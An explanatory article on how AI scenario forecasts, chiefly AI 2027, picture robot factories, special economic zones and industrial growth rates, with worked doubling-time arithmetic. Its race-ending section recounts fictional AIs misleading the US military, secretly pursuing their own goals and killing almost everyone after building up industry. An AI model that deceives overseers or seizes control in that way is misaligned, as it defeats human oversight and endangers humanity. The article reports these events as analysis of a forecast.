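# Robot factories and special economic zones in AI scenario forecasts

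## Scenario forecasts and the arithmetic of doubling

Several forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) published since 2024 end with a robot economy, meaning factories, machines, mines and power plants that AI runs with little or no human labour. In these forecasts, AI systems become able to do the thinking that scientists, engineers and managers do now, and use that ability to design robots and factories. The factories build more robots and factories, and industrial output doubles in about a year instead of a couple of decades. In the best known forecast, governments set aside special economic zones for the new industry, which later spreads into space. No such economy exists today, and the case for expecting one rests on arithmetic about growth and on scenario forecasts, which need some care to read.

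### Dated stories and their authors

A scenario forecast is a dated story of the future that shows concretely what its writers think could happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the AI company OpenAI, described the method in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on. He wanted to work forward in time, whereas most stories, he observed, start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, he said that forecasting differs from science fiction in its purpose, because a novelist wants to entertain or make a point while a forecaster wants to guess correctly.

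Writing a scenario raises questions that forecasters would not have thought to include in a table of probabilities. Kokotajlo's favourite example came from a war game that his team ran while writing. One player had the AIs invent a reliable lie detector for humans. This made treaties easy to verify, but the fictional president also began testing his own officials for loyalty, and the game ended with a coup and a countercoup. Dates are also useful because two people who have each written a dated scenario can look for the year in which their scenarios diverge, and later find out who was right.

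Forecasters can also combine stories with probabilities. *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* describes an exercise in which participants wrote a five-stage story leading up to superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. They then asked how their own forecast of its arrival would change if they saw a colleague's story come true up to a given stage.

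The fullest example of the form is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, who founded a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. Their stated goal is predictive accuracy. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and splits in late 2027 into a race ending, in which AI escapes human control, and a slowdown ending, in which humans keep control.

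Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote *Situational Awareness* with a more urgent purpose. Axios (2024) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that he had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and had since founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wrote the 165 pages as a series of essays that include dates, rather than as a story. He argues that perhaps a few hundred people grasp what is coming and that the American government will have to take charge of it.

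Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 to describe what could go right with AI. He thought a concrete vision would advance the discussion more than a hedged one, but he gave no calendar dates and described only the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He names robotics, manufacturing and energy among the fields that AI could improve, but focuses on health, poverty, governance and work. The essay is therefore relevant to factories mostly for its discussion of the limits of intelligence.

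### What a number in a story can claim

A scenario writer has to give one figure where a careful forecaster would give a range. Readers may then mistake the figure for a confident prediction, which critics of *AI 2027* call the illusion of certainty. Kokotajlo agrees that every added claim makes the whole story less likely, and he told jasmi.news that the chance of literally this story happening is "extremely small". (If each of twenty steps has a 90% chance, given the ones before, all twenty happen about 12% of the time.) He wants more scenarios written, so that readers see a branching tree rather than a single path. By the time of that interview, a contest for alternative scenarios had drawn about 15 entries, most of which he considered low quality.

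The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' modal year for the arrival of AGI, meaning the single most likely one. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. A mode can easily come before a median when an event has an earliest plausible date but could be delayed for a very long time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which most naturally means that there is about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

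The authors also become less confident as the story goes on. They call their account of 2025 and 2026 substantially better grounded than the rest, since it mostly extends existing trends. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page names April 2027 as the last moment that feels to them anywhere close to a robust prediction. The robot factories appear in 2028, so every industrial figure in the story comes after that point.

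The remaining claim is that production could grow at such a rate if superintelligence exists and has money, permission and existing factories to start from. Readers can test that claim against engineering and economics separately from the date, and it may be true even if superintelligence arrives decades late or never.

Kokotajlo's forecasting record gives the new scenario only limited support. Astral Codex Ten credits *What 2026 Looks Like* with a broadly correct account of the following years, apart from errors such as placing American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 instead of 2022 and expecting a wave of AI propaganda that did not come. That is impressive, but the judge was a co-author of the new scenario. The successes also concern software, chips and policy, so they are little evidence of how fast anybody can build a factory.

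### Why the factories come second

The forecasts agree on the order of events. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second part of his series, Aschenbrenner describes AI automating AI research, then solving robotics, and then setting off an industrial explosion. Davidson and Hadshar use the same term in *The industrial explosion*, a research note from the organisation Forethought that they call rough. They mean the rapid acceleration of physical production once machines build the machines that do the work. They too expect it to start later than the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly.

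The main reason is that software, unlike machinery, can be copied almost for free. Once a company has trained a model, it can run another copy on any suitable spare computer. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its best system in September 2027 at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does roughly a year of thinking every week. A second car plant, by contrast, needs land, steel, machine tools, a power connection and lengthy construction, and more thinking cannot eliminate physical delays such as the time concrete takes to set. *The industrial explosion* says that the feedback loop in which robots make more robots has a longer time lag than the one in which AI makes smarter AI.

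Amodei takes a more general approach, applying the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. The marginal return to labour or capital is the extra output from one more unit of it. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Where it helps little, other factors limit progress, such as the speed of experiments, missing data, the law or physics. He expects these factors to limit the benefits of intelligence heavily at first, and less over time as greater intelligence makes it possible to work round them.

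The order can be disputed, though. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander describes the sceptic's alternative, in which AI research depends on ever more computer chips. AI gets a little smarter, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the new chips to get a little smarter again. Physical and cognitive change advance together over decades, so superintelligence never arrives in an otherwise unchanged world.

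The scenario team replies that better algorithms extract more from the same chips, and that such improvements account for about half of AI's progress since 2020. The sceptic answers that finding better algorithms requires experiments, which also need chips. The evidence here is thin. The team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no additional computing power, and most said somewhat faster. Those answers are guesses, and working somewhat faster would have to compound a good deal to produce superintelligence within a year or so. The scenario is partly consistent with the sceptic's point, since its 300,000 fast copies speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold because they spend so much of their time short of computing power for experiments.

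### Growth rates and doubling times

Economists usually report growth as a percentage per year, while the scenarios more often give a doubling time, the time an economy or a stock of robots takes to become twice as large. Converting one into the other is simple. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *t* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*) to the power *t*. Setting that equal to 2 gives

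doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*),

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. For low rates there is a shortcut, which is to divide 70 by the percentage. It works well at 3.5% and badly at 100%, where it gives about eight months instead of a year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | about 20 years | 1.4 | about 200 years |
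| 10% | about 7 years | 2.6 | about 73 years |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 14 | about 26 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 | 10 years |

The top row matches the remark in *AI 2027* that the modern human economy doubles "every twenty years or so". To double within a decade, as China has done, an economy needs to grow a little over 7% a year. The bottom row roughly matches the scenario's pace for a self-sufficient robot economy in 2028. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses standard data on American industry to estimate a similar pace for a fully automated economy. For shorter doubling times, percentages become unwieldy. Doubling every six months is growth of 300% a year, and doubling every month is about 409,500%.

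Ten doublings multiply the starting amount by 1,024, or about three orders of magnitude, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The term can mislead when authors apply it to the growth rate rather than the size of the economy. *AI 2027* depicts growth accelerating by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which means that the economy grows about 32 times as fast, not that it becomes 32 times larger. Starting from 3.5% a year, this gives growth of roughly 110% a year, or a doubling in about eleven months.

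When a quantity doubles repeatedly, most of the growth comes in the last few doublings. If a stock of one million robots doubled every year and none wore out, there would be about a billion after ten years, half of them built in the tenth year. For most of the decade, the stock would be growing quickly but would still be small compared with the world's human workforce.

Errors in the doubling time matter more than errors in the initial stock. If the initial stock is ten times smaller than the forecaster believed, the stock reaches a billion robots a little over three years late. If the doubling time is two years instead of one, the stock grows 32-fold in ten years instead of about a thousandfold. This is why much of the disagreement about robot economies is about the doubling time and how long it can last. The formula cannot settle either question, because it holds only if the supply of every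 input, from copper to electricity, keeps pace with the robots or designers learn to use less of it.

### GDP and physical output

The meaning of a doubling also depends on what is doubling. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period. Statisticians add it up in money because products as different as haircuts and lorries have no other common unit. Physical output is measured in units such as tonnes, machines and kilowatt-hours. GDP and physical output usually rise together, but they can diverge when some goods become very cheap.

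A hypothetical small economy makes 100 robots a year at $100,000 each, worth $10 million in all, and $90 million of everything else. A few years later it makes 10,000 robots at $2,000 each, worth $20 million, while the rest has not changed in quantity or price. Robot production has risen a hundredfold, but GDP at current prices has risen 10%, from $100 million to $110 million.

Correcting for the change in prices, as "real" GDP attempts to do, does not give a single obvious growth figure for the same factories either. If a statistician values both years at the old prices, the economy has grown almost elevenfold, because each new robot counts as $100,000. At the new prices, it has grown by 22%. American statisticians take a geometric average of two such calculations, which here gives about 3.6-fold growth.

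GDP can also grow faster than physical production. In *AI 2027*, GDP is already "ballooning" over the 2027 holiday season because of new software, months before the robot factories open. To estimate how fast a robot economy might grow, *AI 2027* compares the time the human economy takes to double its GDP with the time a car factory takes to produce its own weight in cars. The comparison is suggestive, but the first is based on monetary value and the second on tonnes. A factory that has produced its own weight in cars has not produced another factory, and buyers may value the thousandth car less than the first.

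Physical measures also miss some differences in value and quality. A tonne of gravel counts the same as a tonne of jet engines, and a count of robots ignores whether the later ones are better. Machines and kilowatt-hours are still usually more useful measures for questions about weapons, mining or space launches, while GDP is more informative about what people are willing to pay for.

### Special economic zones in ordinary use

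A special economic zone (SEZ) is an area where a government applies different, usually lighter, rules to business than in the rest of the country. Firms inside it may pay lower taxes and import duties, get their permits from a single office, or hire workers and lease land on easier terms. Governments set up zones to attract investment and exports, and sometimes to test a reform in one place before adopting it nationwide. The most famous is Shenzhen, which China opened to foreign investors in 1980 and which grew from towns and villages next to Hong Kong into one of the world's major manufacturing cities. Free ports and export processing zones are similar arrangements.

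An ordinary special economic zone relaxes some laws but keeps others, normally including criminal law, and lets firms decide what to make. In the zones in *AI 2027*, governments also waive red tape, but an AI acts as central planner.

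## What AI 2027 says happens to industry, 2028 to 2035

AI-run special economic zones appear in both endings of *AI 2027*, a few months after the story splits. In October 2027, a joint committee of OpenBrain and the American government hears evidence that the company's best system, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent system from an older one. The choice determines who ends up controlling the robot economy but has little effect on how soon it appears.

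### The race ending

Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which OpenBrain deploys internally in November 2027. Agent-5 is superintelligent by the end of the year. Its copies think at about 200 times human speed, so by mid-2028 they have experienced roughly a century of subjective time. OpenBrain then releases the system to the public. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, and China's AI makes the same argument to Beijing about the United States. Both countries create networks of special economic zones to speed up their arms programmes. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs elsewhere build factories in the zones, following the AI's instructions.

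By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million new robots a month. AI 2027 estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it had to make everything it used. Because it can trade with the ordinary economy, it doubles faster than that, though the scenario gives no figure for how much faster. In the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that trade helps most at the beginning, when the zones are small and there is plenty of existing equipment to take over. Later, the zones can make more for themselves, and they need more than the human economy could supply.

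In 2029, the two countries agree to end the arms race and replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the goals of the old ones. The zones keep growing after the deal, and by late 2029 they are so overcrowded with robots and factories that new ones open around the world. Early investors are trillionaires by then, so few governments need persuading. Large numbers of drones leave the zones to speed up the manufacturing needed for space exploration. A few human industries still sell to the robot economy. AI 2027's notes give the example of people who find old equipment and take it to collection sites for scrap.

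By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the old and new zones and large parts of the ocean, and it is growing too fast to avoid pollution. Consensus-1 gets permission to build in areas that humans had kept for themselves. For about three months it covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety research podcast, Lifland said that the AIs are in no hurry and wait until they are extremely likely to be able to survive on their own. Slower factory construction would therefore presumably postpone the takeover.

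By 2035, the last industrial milestone in the story, trillions of tonnes of planetary material have gone into space and become rings of satellites orbiting the sun. According to a note, the AI could take the material from Mercury and the asteroids if it wanted to preserve the Earth. AI 2027 gives no robot count, output figure or growth rate for the preceding five years, so readers cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind the milestone.

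### The slowdown ending

By February 2028, OpenBrain has a system called Safer-3 that is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The American president decides to try to outrun China, and both countries announce special economic zones. The AIs design new robots at superhuman speed, but people still have to buy, assemble and transport physical equipment, which limits progress. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, starts buying and converting car factories. AI 2027 puts projected output at a million robots a month by mid-year.

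Superintelligence arrives in April with Safer-4, and by May the zones are running, mostly with factories that make robots and specialised industrial machinery. The new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most types of movement, and one can walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, a test associated with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. There are still too few robots to take everybody's job. In June, factories around the world are working round the clock with shifts of newly recruited humans. In July, the AIs negotiate a treaty between the two countries and the arms race eases, but the number of robots and factories is still growing exponentially in October.

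The story includes much less about industry after that. In 2029 robots are common, and there are fusion power stations and flying cars. Around 2030 the rockets start launching, and people begin to settle the solar system. This ending has no equivalent of the satellites of 2035, although AI 2027 predicts in a note that the world will change much more dramatically by about then.

| Date | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
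|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Agent-5 is superintelligent | OpenBrain has a safer but weaker system |
| February 2028 | | Both countries announce zones; car plant conversion begins |
| April to May 2028 | | Superintelligence arrives; zones are running |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 is in public use; zones follow during the year | Projected output of a million robots a month |
| End of 2028 | A million new robots a month; doubling time of about a year if self-sufficient, shorter with trade | Growth is still exponential in October; no figure given |
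| Late 2029 | New zones around the world | Robots are commonplace |
| Early 2030 | Zones and large parts of the ocean are full | |
| Rest of 2030 | Factories spread over prairies and ice caps; AI kills almost all humans | Rockets launch; settlement of the solar system begins |
| 2035 | Trillions of tonnes of material are in orbit round the sun | No milestone |

As the table shows, robot production is due to reach a million a month about half a year earlier in the slowdown ending than in the race ending, although superintelligence arrives about four months later. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the one for mid-2028 is a projection that the story never confirms. The slowdown ending was also written afterwards, as a separate branch, and AI 2027 does not comment on the difference. Half a year is well within the forecast's uncertainty, so it would be a mistake to read much into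 the gap. But "slowdown" clearly refers to AI development, not to factory building.

### What counts as a robot

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the figure of a million robots a month covers "various kinds of new robots", with humanoids, autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment as examples. Kokotajlo and Lifland confirm in a note that it is a total across all the new kinds. According to another note, many of the robots meant for factories and building sites cannot move and would be better described as machine tools or laboratory equipment. One example is a metal 3D printer far more precise than today's. The robots built for war include drones and missiles.

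The race ending does not define "robot". Its account of the robot economy is almost word for word the same as the other ending's, so the same broad meaning probably applies.

This makes the figure hard to use. A humanoid that can do most manual jobs adds roughly one worker to the economy, or several if it works day and night. An immobile machine tool may add much more output or much less, and a missile adds none. If a tenth of the machines were humanoids, the zones would gain 1.2 million general-purpose workers a year at the rate reached in late 2028, which is fewer than many countries gain from school leavers. AI 2027 gives no breakdown, so the true share could be far from a tenth. It also doesn't give the weight, price or working life of a typical machine, any of which would help readers convert the count into productive capacity.

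While connected to the internet, the machines are smarter than humans because large AIs in data centres can control them remotely. Without a connection, they rely on smaller onboard AIs, which can manage most simple jobs. The monthly count therefore leaves out the part of the robot economy's capacity that is in data centres.

### Where the output goes

In the race ending, most of the new manufacturing capacity makes more manufacturing capacity, while some makes consumer goods and some makes weapons. Similarly, in the slowdown ending, most robots go to factories and construction sites and many go to war, and the Pentagon has first claim on them. Neither ending gives percentages.

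The missing percentages matter because an economy can grow only from the output it reinvests. Suppose a group of factories could duplicate itself in a year by devoting all its output to the task. If it spent 40% of its output on weapons and consumer goods instead, it would grow by 60% in the first year, and at that rate it would take nearly 18 months to double. If it reinvested 80%, it would take about 14 months. A "majority" could mean either 60% or 80%. AI 2027 does not make clear whether its doubling time of about a year allows for weapons and consumer goods or assumes that all output is reinvested.

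### Growth 1.5 orders of magnitude faster

The authors summarise the whole industrial story in one number, the acceleration of economic growth by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. A note converts this into doubling times. If the economy doubles every 20 years today, growth one order of magnitude faster means doubling in two years, and growth two orders of magnitude faster means doubling in 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. For 1.5 orders of magnitude the calculation is

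20 years ÷ 10^1.5 = 20 ÷ 31.6 ≈ 0.63 years,

or between seven and eight months. An economy growing at that speed triples in a year. Applying the same factor to the annual growth rate gives the slower doubling time of eleven months, because growth compounds within each year, an effect that is negligible at 3.5% and large at 110%. The note works with doubling times, so seven to eight months is the figure that the authors have in mind.

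It fits reasonably well with the doubling time of about a year for self-sufficient zones. Shortening the doubling time from 20 years to one is an acceleration of 1.3 orders of magnitude, and trade with the human economy, or better technology later, could provide the rest of the acceleration.

It is less clear which economy the number describes. The world economy cannot triple in a year while the zones are still a small part of it. If the robot economy began at 1% of the total and tripled every year while everything else grew at 3.5%, total growth in the first year would be only about 5.5%. The robot economy would need a little over four years to become as large as the rest. In the race ending, humans realise in 2029 that they are obsolete, within about a year of the zones' first full-scale production. So either the zones start much larger than 1% of the economy, which the trillions of dollars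 from Wall Street might allow, or they grow faster than the summary number implies.

The ocean raises the same difficulty. Suppose that production in the race ending rose steadily from nothing in mid-2028 to a million robots a month that December, then tripled every year. That would make about 30 million robots by the end of February 2030. American car plants would take two and a half years to build that many cars at the scenario's figure of about a million a month. The ocean covers about 360 million square kilometres, so even if "large parts" meant only a tenth of it, there would be more than a square kilometre of water for every robot on Earth.

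There are two ways to reconcile this. Floating factories and solar panels, which do not count as robots, could cover a great deal of sea, or growth in 2029 could be far more than 1.5 orders of magnitude faster than today's. AI 2027 says the doubling time might eventually fall to weeks or less but gives no date, and an economy that doubled every few weeks would far exceed the scenario's summary number. The figures for 2028 and the picture of 2030 probably reflect different levels of ambition, and a reader can accept the first without accepting the second.

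### How firmly the authors hold these dates

AI 2027 says that the climb in 2027 from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses all humans could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster than it depicts. Any such error would also shift the industrial dates. It compares forecasting robot economies to asking the inventors of the steam engine about the performance of modern car factories.

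Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the most important points, such as timelines, misalignment and government involvement. It then had to fill in many details that it knew were individually improbable. The team gave the AIs' precise goals, for instance, a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Lifland did not place the industrial figures in either group, but they look more like the filled-in details. The team published separate forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals, timelines and takeoff speed, but not of robot production. For the robot economy, it offered a short explanatory box and referred readers to Forethought's few pages on the industrial explosion, with which it "basically" agreed.

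AI 2027 has robot factories opening in 2028, which was somewhat early by its team's own estimates even when the scenario was published. The timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. His median had moved later by publication, but the team kept the dates because shifting the story by a year or two would have meant a great deal of rewriting. On 22 November 2025, the team added a note to the website, "to prevent misunderstandings", about the gap between their modal year and their medians.

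### Reality against the scenario's pace

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the scenario with events so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo took each of their own numerical predictions for 2025 and estimated how fast reality was moving towards it. A score of 1 meant that reality was keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 that it was moving half as fast. They had predicted that the best model would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the $18 billion they had predicted.

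Overall progress is estimated at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75% and their median is 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the overall estimate was meant to keep those from dominating.

If that pace continued, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, which spans 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves their estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

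Two months later, in April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported that AI coding agents had progressed faster than the team expected. His median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead published the newest revision, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in August. Their timelines "got slightly shorter" again, and they were somewhat more confident in them because of better modelling and evidence.

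None of these updates gives new dates for the factories, but they can be roughly estimated. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was about one year and Lifland's about two. In the race ending, the zones reach a million robots a month one year after superintelligence. Adding these intervals to the April medians puts that level of production in about mid-2030 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland, compared with the end of 2028 in the story. Medians do not strictly add up, and the calculation assumes that industry would still reach that level one year after superintelligence.

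The 65% figure is relevant to when the industrial part of the scenario starts, but it can't be used to test that assumption, because all 15 predictions are about software, chips, money and similar subjects.

### Whether the industrial part has changed

AI 2027's industrial forecast does not appear to have been revised. When Lifland summarised the scenario on AXRP in August 2026, the industrial explosion still came in 2028, with robots building more robots, but he was not making a new forecast. The AI Futures Project's posts from July to early October 2026 cover timelines, regulation, Senate testimony and a new scenario, and none is mainly about the growth of robot production.

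The closest thing to an update is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the same team in July 2026, though it recommends what governments should do and does not forecast what they will do. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, superintelligence arrives in 2040, and the slowdown would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year". They presumably mean that the economy itself doubles each year, since a growth rate that doubled annually would soon become absurd. That is close to the pace that *AI 2027* gave its self-sufficient zones, but in *Plan A* the economy reaches it before superintelligence exists.

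## How other scenarios picture industry after advanced AI

Writers who agree that AI will soon do most intellectual work still disagree widely about the industry that would follow. Their growth figures for the 2030s range from about 5% a year to several doublings a year. *AI 2027* gives self-sufficient zones a doubling time of about a year, which is towards the fast end. The figures differ partly because the writers hold different beliefs about machines and experiments, and partly because they had different aims. One wanted to alarm a government, another to describe a hope, and another to propose a treaty.

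### A new era of growth

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects people to do a great deal of construction before superintelligence exists. Companies spend many trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and power supply, and American electricity production grows by tens of percent by the end of the decade. Robots come later. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he treats robotics as mainly a software problem, which automated AI researchers could solve quickly. AI then replaces human factory managers and directs human workers until robots replace them too. He imagines self-replicating factories, which make all the parts of more factories like themselves, quickly covering the Nevada desert.

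He thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more, and quite possibly several doublings a year. Over a decade, growth of 30% a year would multiply the size of the economy by about 14, and two doublings a year would multiply it by about a million. With a range this wide, he is predicting a change in the kind of growth but saying little about its speed.

His historical evidence is a table of growth eras, with figures from the economist Robin Hanson.

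| Era | When it began to dominate | Doubling time of the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Science and commerce | 1730 | 58 years |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years |
| Superintelligence | 2030, with a question mark | Left open |

The table shows that growth has sped up before, which is a reason to doubt that it must stay at a few percent a year. It is much less useful for predicting the next growth rate. The doubling time became about 267 times shorter with farming, 15 times shorter with science and commerce, and four times shorter with industry. If the next change were as large as the one industry brought, the world economy would double about every four years. A change as large as the one from science and commerce would shorten the doubling time to one year, and one as large as the change from farming would shorten it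 to about three weeks. Three transitions are a very small sample, and the figures for early eras depend largely on guesses about population.

Aschenbrenner adds that rapid growth follows fairly directly from economists' models. This is true if machines can replace all human labour, an assumption many economists dispute.

He also accepts that society will create obstacles. Rules may require human doctors and lawyers long after AI is better at both jobs, and people may resist the spread of robot factories. These obstacles would hold down GDP. But he expects an industrial explosion wherever people remove them, and thinks competition between countries might force them to do so for military production.

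### What a lead in factories is worth

Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". In his scenario, AI does decades of weapons research in a few years, and robot factories build the resulting weapons, from drone swarms to missile defences. He compares a lead of perhaps one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He expects the American government to foresee this and start some kind of AGI project of its own by 2027 or 2028.

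The Gulf War comparison is imperfect because the coalition had already built its weapons in quantity, whereas a country with better AI has to turn its designs into machines. How much a lead matters then depends on the doubling time. Suppose two countries follow the same path of industrial growth, one of them two years ahead. At 30% growth a year, the leader's robot economy is always 1.7 times as large as its rival's. With one doubling a year, it is four times as large, and with two doublings a year, 16 times. At the slow end of Aschenbrenner's range, the advantage is useful but hardly decisive. He also argues that early superintelligence might disable an enemy's forces by hacking, which does not depend on factories.

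Alexander, who helped write Plan A, makes a similar calculation in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the American economy grows at 150% a year and the Chinese economy at 100%, after ten years the American economy is nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start. Aschenbrenner treats such gaps as a reason for the United States to stay ahead, but Alexander thinks they could start an arms race, and that both countries should therefore limit their growth and let each other inspect it.

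### What intelligence cannot hurry

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* starts from an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. It has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei lists five things that limit how much additional intelligence helps. He wrote the list with biology and science in mind, but it applies to factories too.

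The first is the speed of the outside world. Hardware takes time to build, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each depends on the last one's result. If a new machine tool needs ten prototypes in sequence and each takes a month to make and test, the work takes ten months, however fast the designer thinks. Simulation may reduce the number of prototypes, but somebody has to check the simulation against real machines.

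Data may also be missing. Amodei's example is particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Factory designers have more data, since machines produce measurements constantly, but nobody has records of how a new alloy behaves after five years of use.

Weather and other chaotic systems magnify small errors, so even a far better forecaster can predict them only slightly further ahead. Amodei is similarly sceptical that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the problem of matching supply to demand centrally without market prices. Even if it could, he does not think governments should hand economic policy over to it. This is close to a direct objection to the zones in *AI 2027*, where an AI does the planning. But planning a zone that mainly makes robots and machine tools is simpler than planning the economy of a country with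 hundreds of millions of customers with different tastes. Large companies already plan production internally on the scale of such a zone.

Humans impose limits too, through laws, habits and fears. Amodei mentions nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but achieved much less than they could have. The last limits are physical laws, such as the minimum energy needed for computation. These seem to matter least of the five for manufacturing, because ordinary factories run far from the limits of physics.

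Amodei expects these limits to loosen, so his list is an argument for delay more than for a permanent ceiling. His growth figures are modest compared with those in *AI 2027*. As a "dream scenario", he suggests that poorer countries might grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He thinks this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present GDP per person in five to ten years. Ten years is more realistic, because China's GDP per person is about $13,000, or 6.5 times sub-Saharan Africa's roughly $2,000, and ten years of 20% growth multiplies output by 6.2. Population growth would make catching up take longer.

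In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible, this time without limiting the figure to poorer countries. At that rate, the economy would double every four to seven years. China has grown by about 10% a year for long periods, though by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

Rudolf's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, published shortly before *AI 2027* in early 2025, is a story that reaches a similar view. From about 2028, AIs do AI research at unprecedented speed, yet the economy grows only about 5% a year around the start of the 2030s. AIs remain roughly human-level at long projects with no clear measure of success, so people still decide the strategy of companies and governments. Rudolf has explained that AI progress does not slow down in his story, though some of it requires expensive experiments.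 People barely notice the improvements because by then hardly anything in the economy is limited by a lack of raw intelligence, or in Amodei's terms, because the marginal returns have fallen.

Rudolf's scenario has a robot economy by 2040, when automated factories on Mars are growing exponentially and are due to cover the planet by 2055. If they double once a year, they must already cover about 4,400 square kilometres in 2040, which implies a large programme of launches and construction during the 2030s. Some readers who expected superintelligence to transform industry found this far too slow. One thought that, by that stage, a robot economy that could reproduce as quickly as grass might be only a year or two away, while Rudolf's timetable suggests annual doublings for decades.

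Both sides of that exchange accept that machines will build machines, but they disagree about how different the machinery will be from today's. If AI-designed factories still resemble current ones, annual doublings are already fast. The readers' timetable requires a new kind of industrial technology, and Rudolf's story shows no such technology by 2040.

### Growth under a treaty

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, recommends an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI reaches the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and both countries then hold it there for several years while researchers work on making it safe. All the growth before 2040 therefore comes from AI roughly as capable as the best people, but cheaper, faster and far more numerous.

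The economic growth forecast under Plan A would be unprecedented. *Introducing Plan A* predicts "double-digit and even triple-digit yearly GDP growth" and refers doubtful readers to the plan's Economics Supplement. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, is more specific and has American output growing by slightly more than 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which accompanies a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, puts growth at about 85% by 2032–33. At those rates, an economy doubles in about 14 months.

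A footnote in the plan, quoted by a reader of the announcement, puts the growth of world GDP during the 2030s at roughly 200-fold, or about 70% a year on average. The two sets of figures are compatible if the world keeps pace with the United States. Seven years of 80% growth would multiply output by about 61, and growth of just under 50% a year from 2030 to 2032 would supply the rest. Triple-digit growth must then be limited to particular years or countries.

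Unusually, governments set the limit on production deliberately. They keep AI-run industry inside monitored special economic zones and restrict the number of robots and chips. Under the plan's text, as quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, production of robots and computing power may grow "only" fourfold each year. The American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots, about one for every two American workers, and computing power equal to five billion H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip). Companies must buy a permit for each robot, at around $200,000.

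Companies pay the permit price on top of the cost of the robot, so they must expect each robot to earn far more than it costs to make. At that price, 80 million permits would be worth $16 trillion, over half of America's GDP in 2025. The reviewer suspects the price would be even higher under the plan's assumptions.

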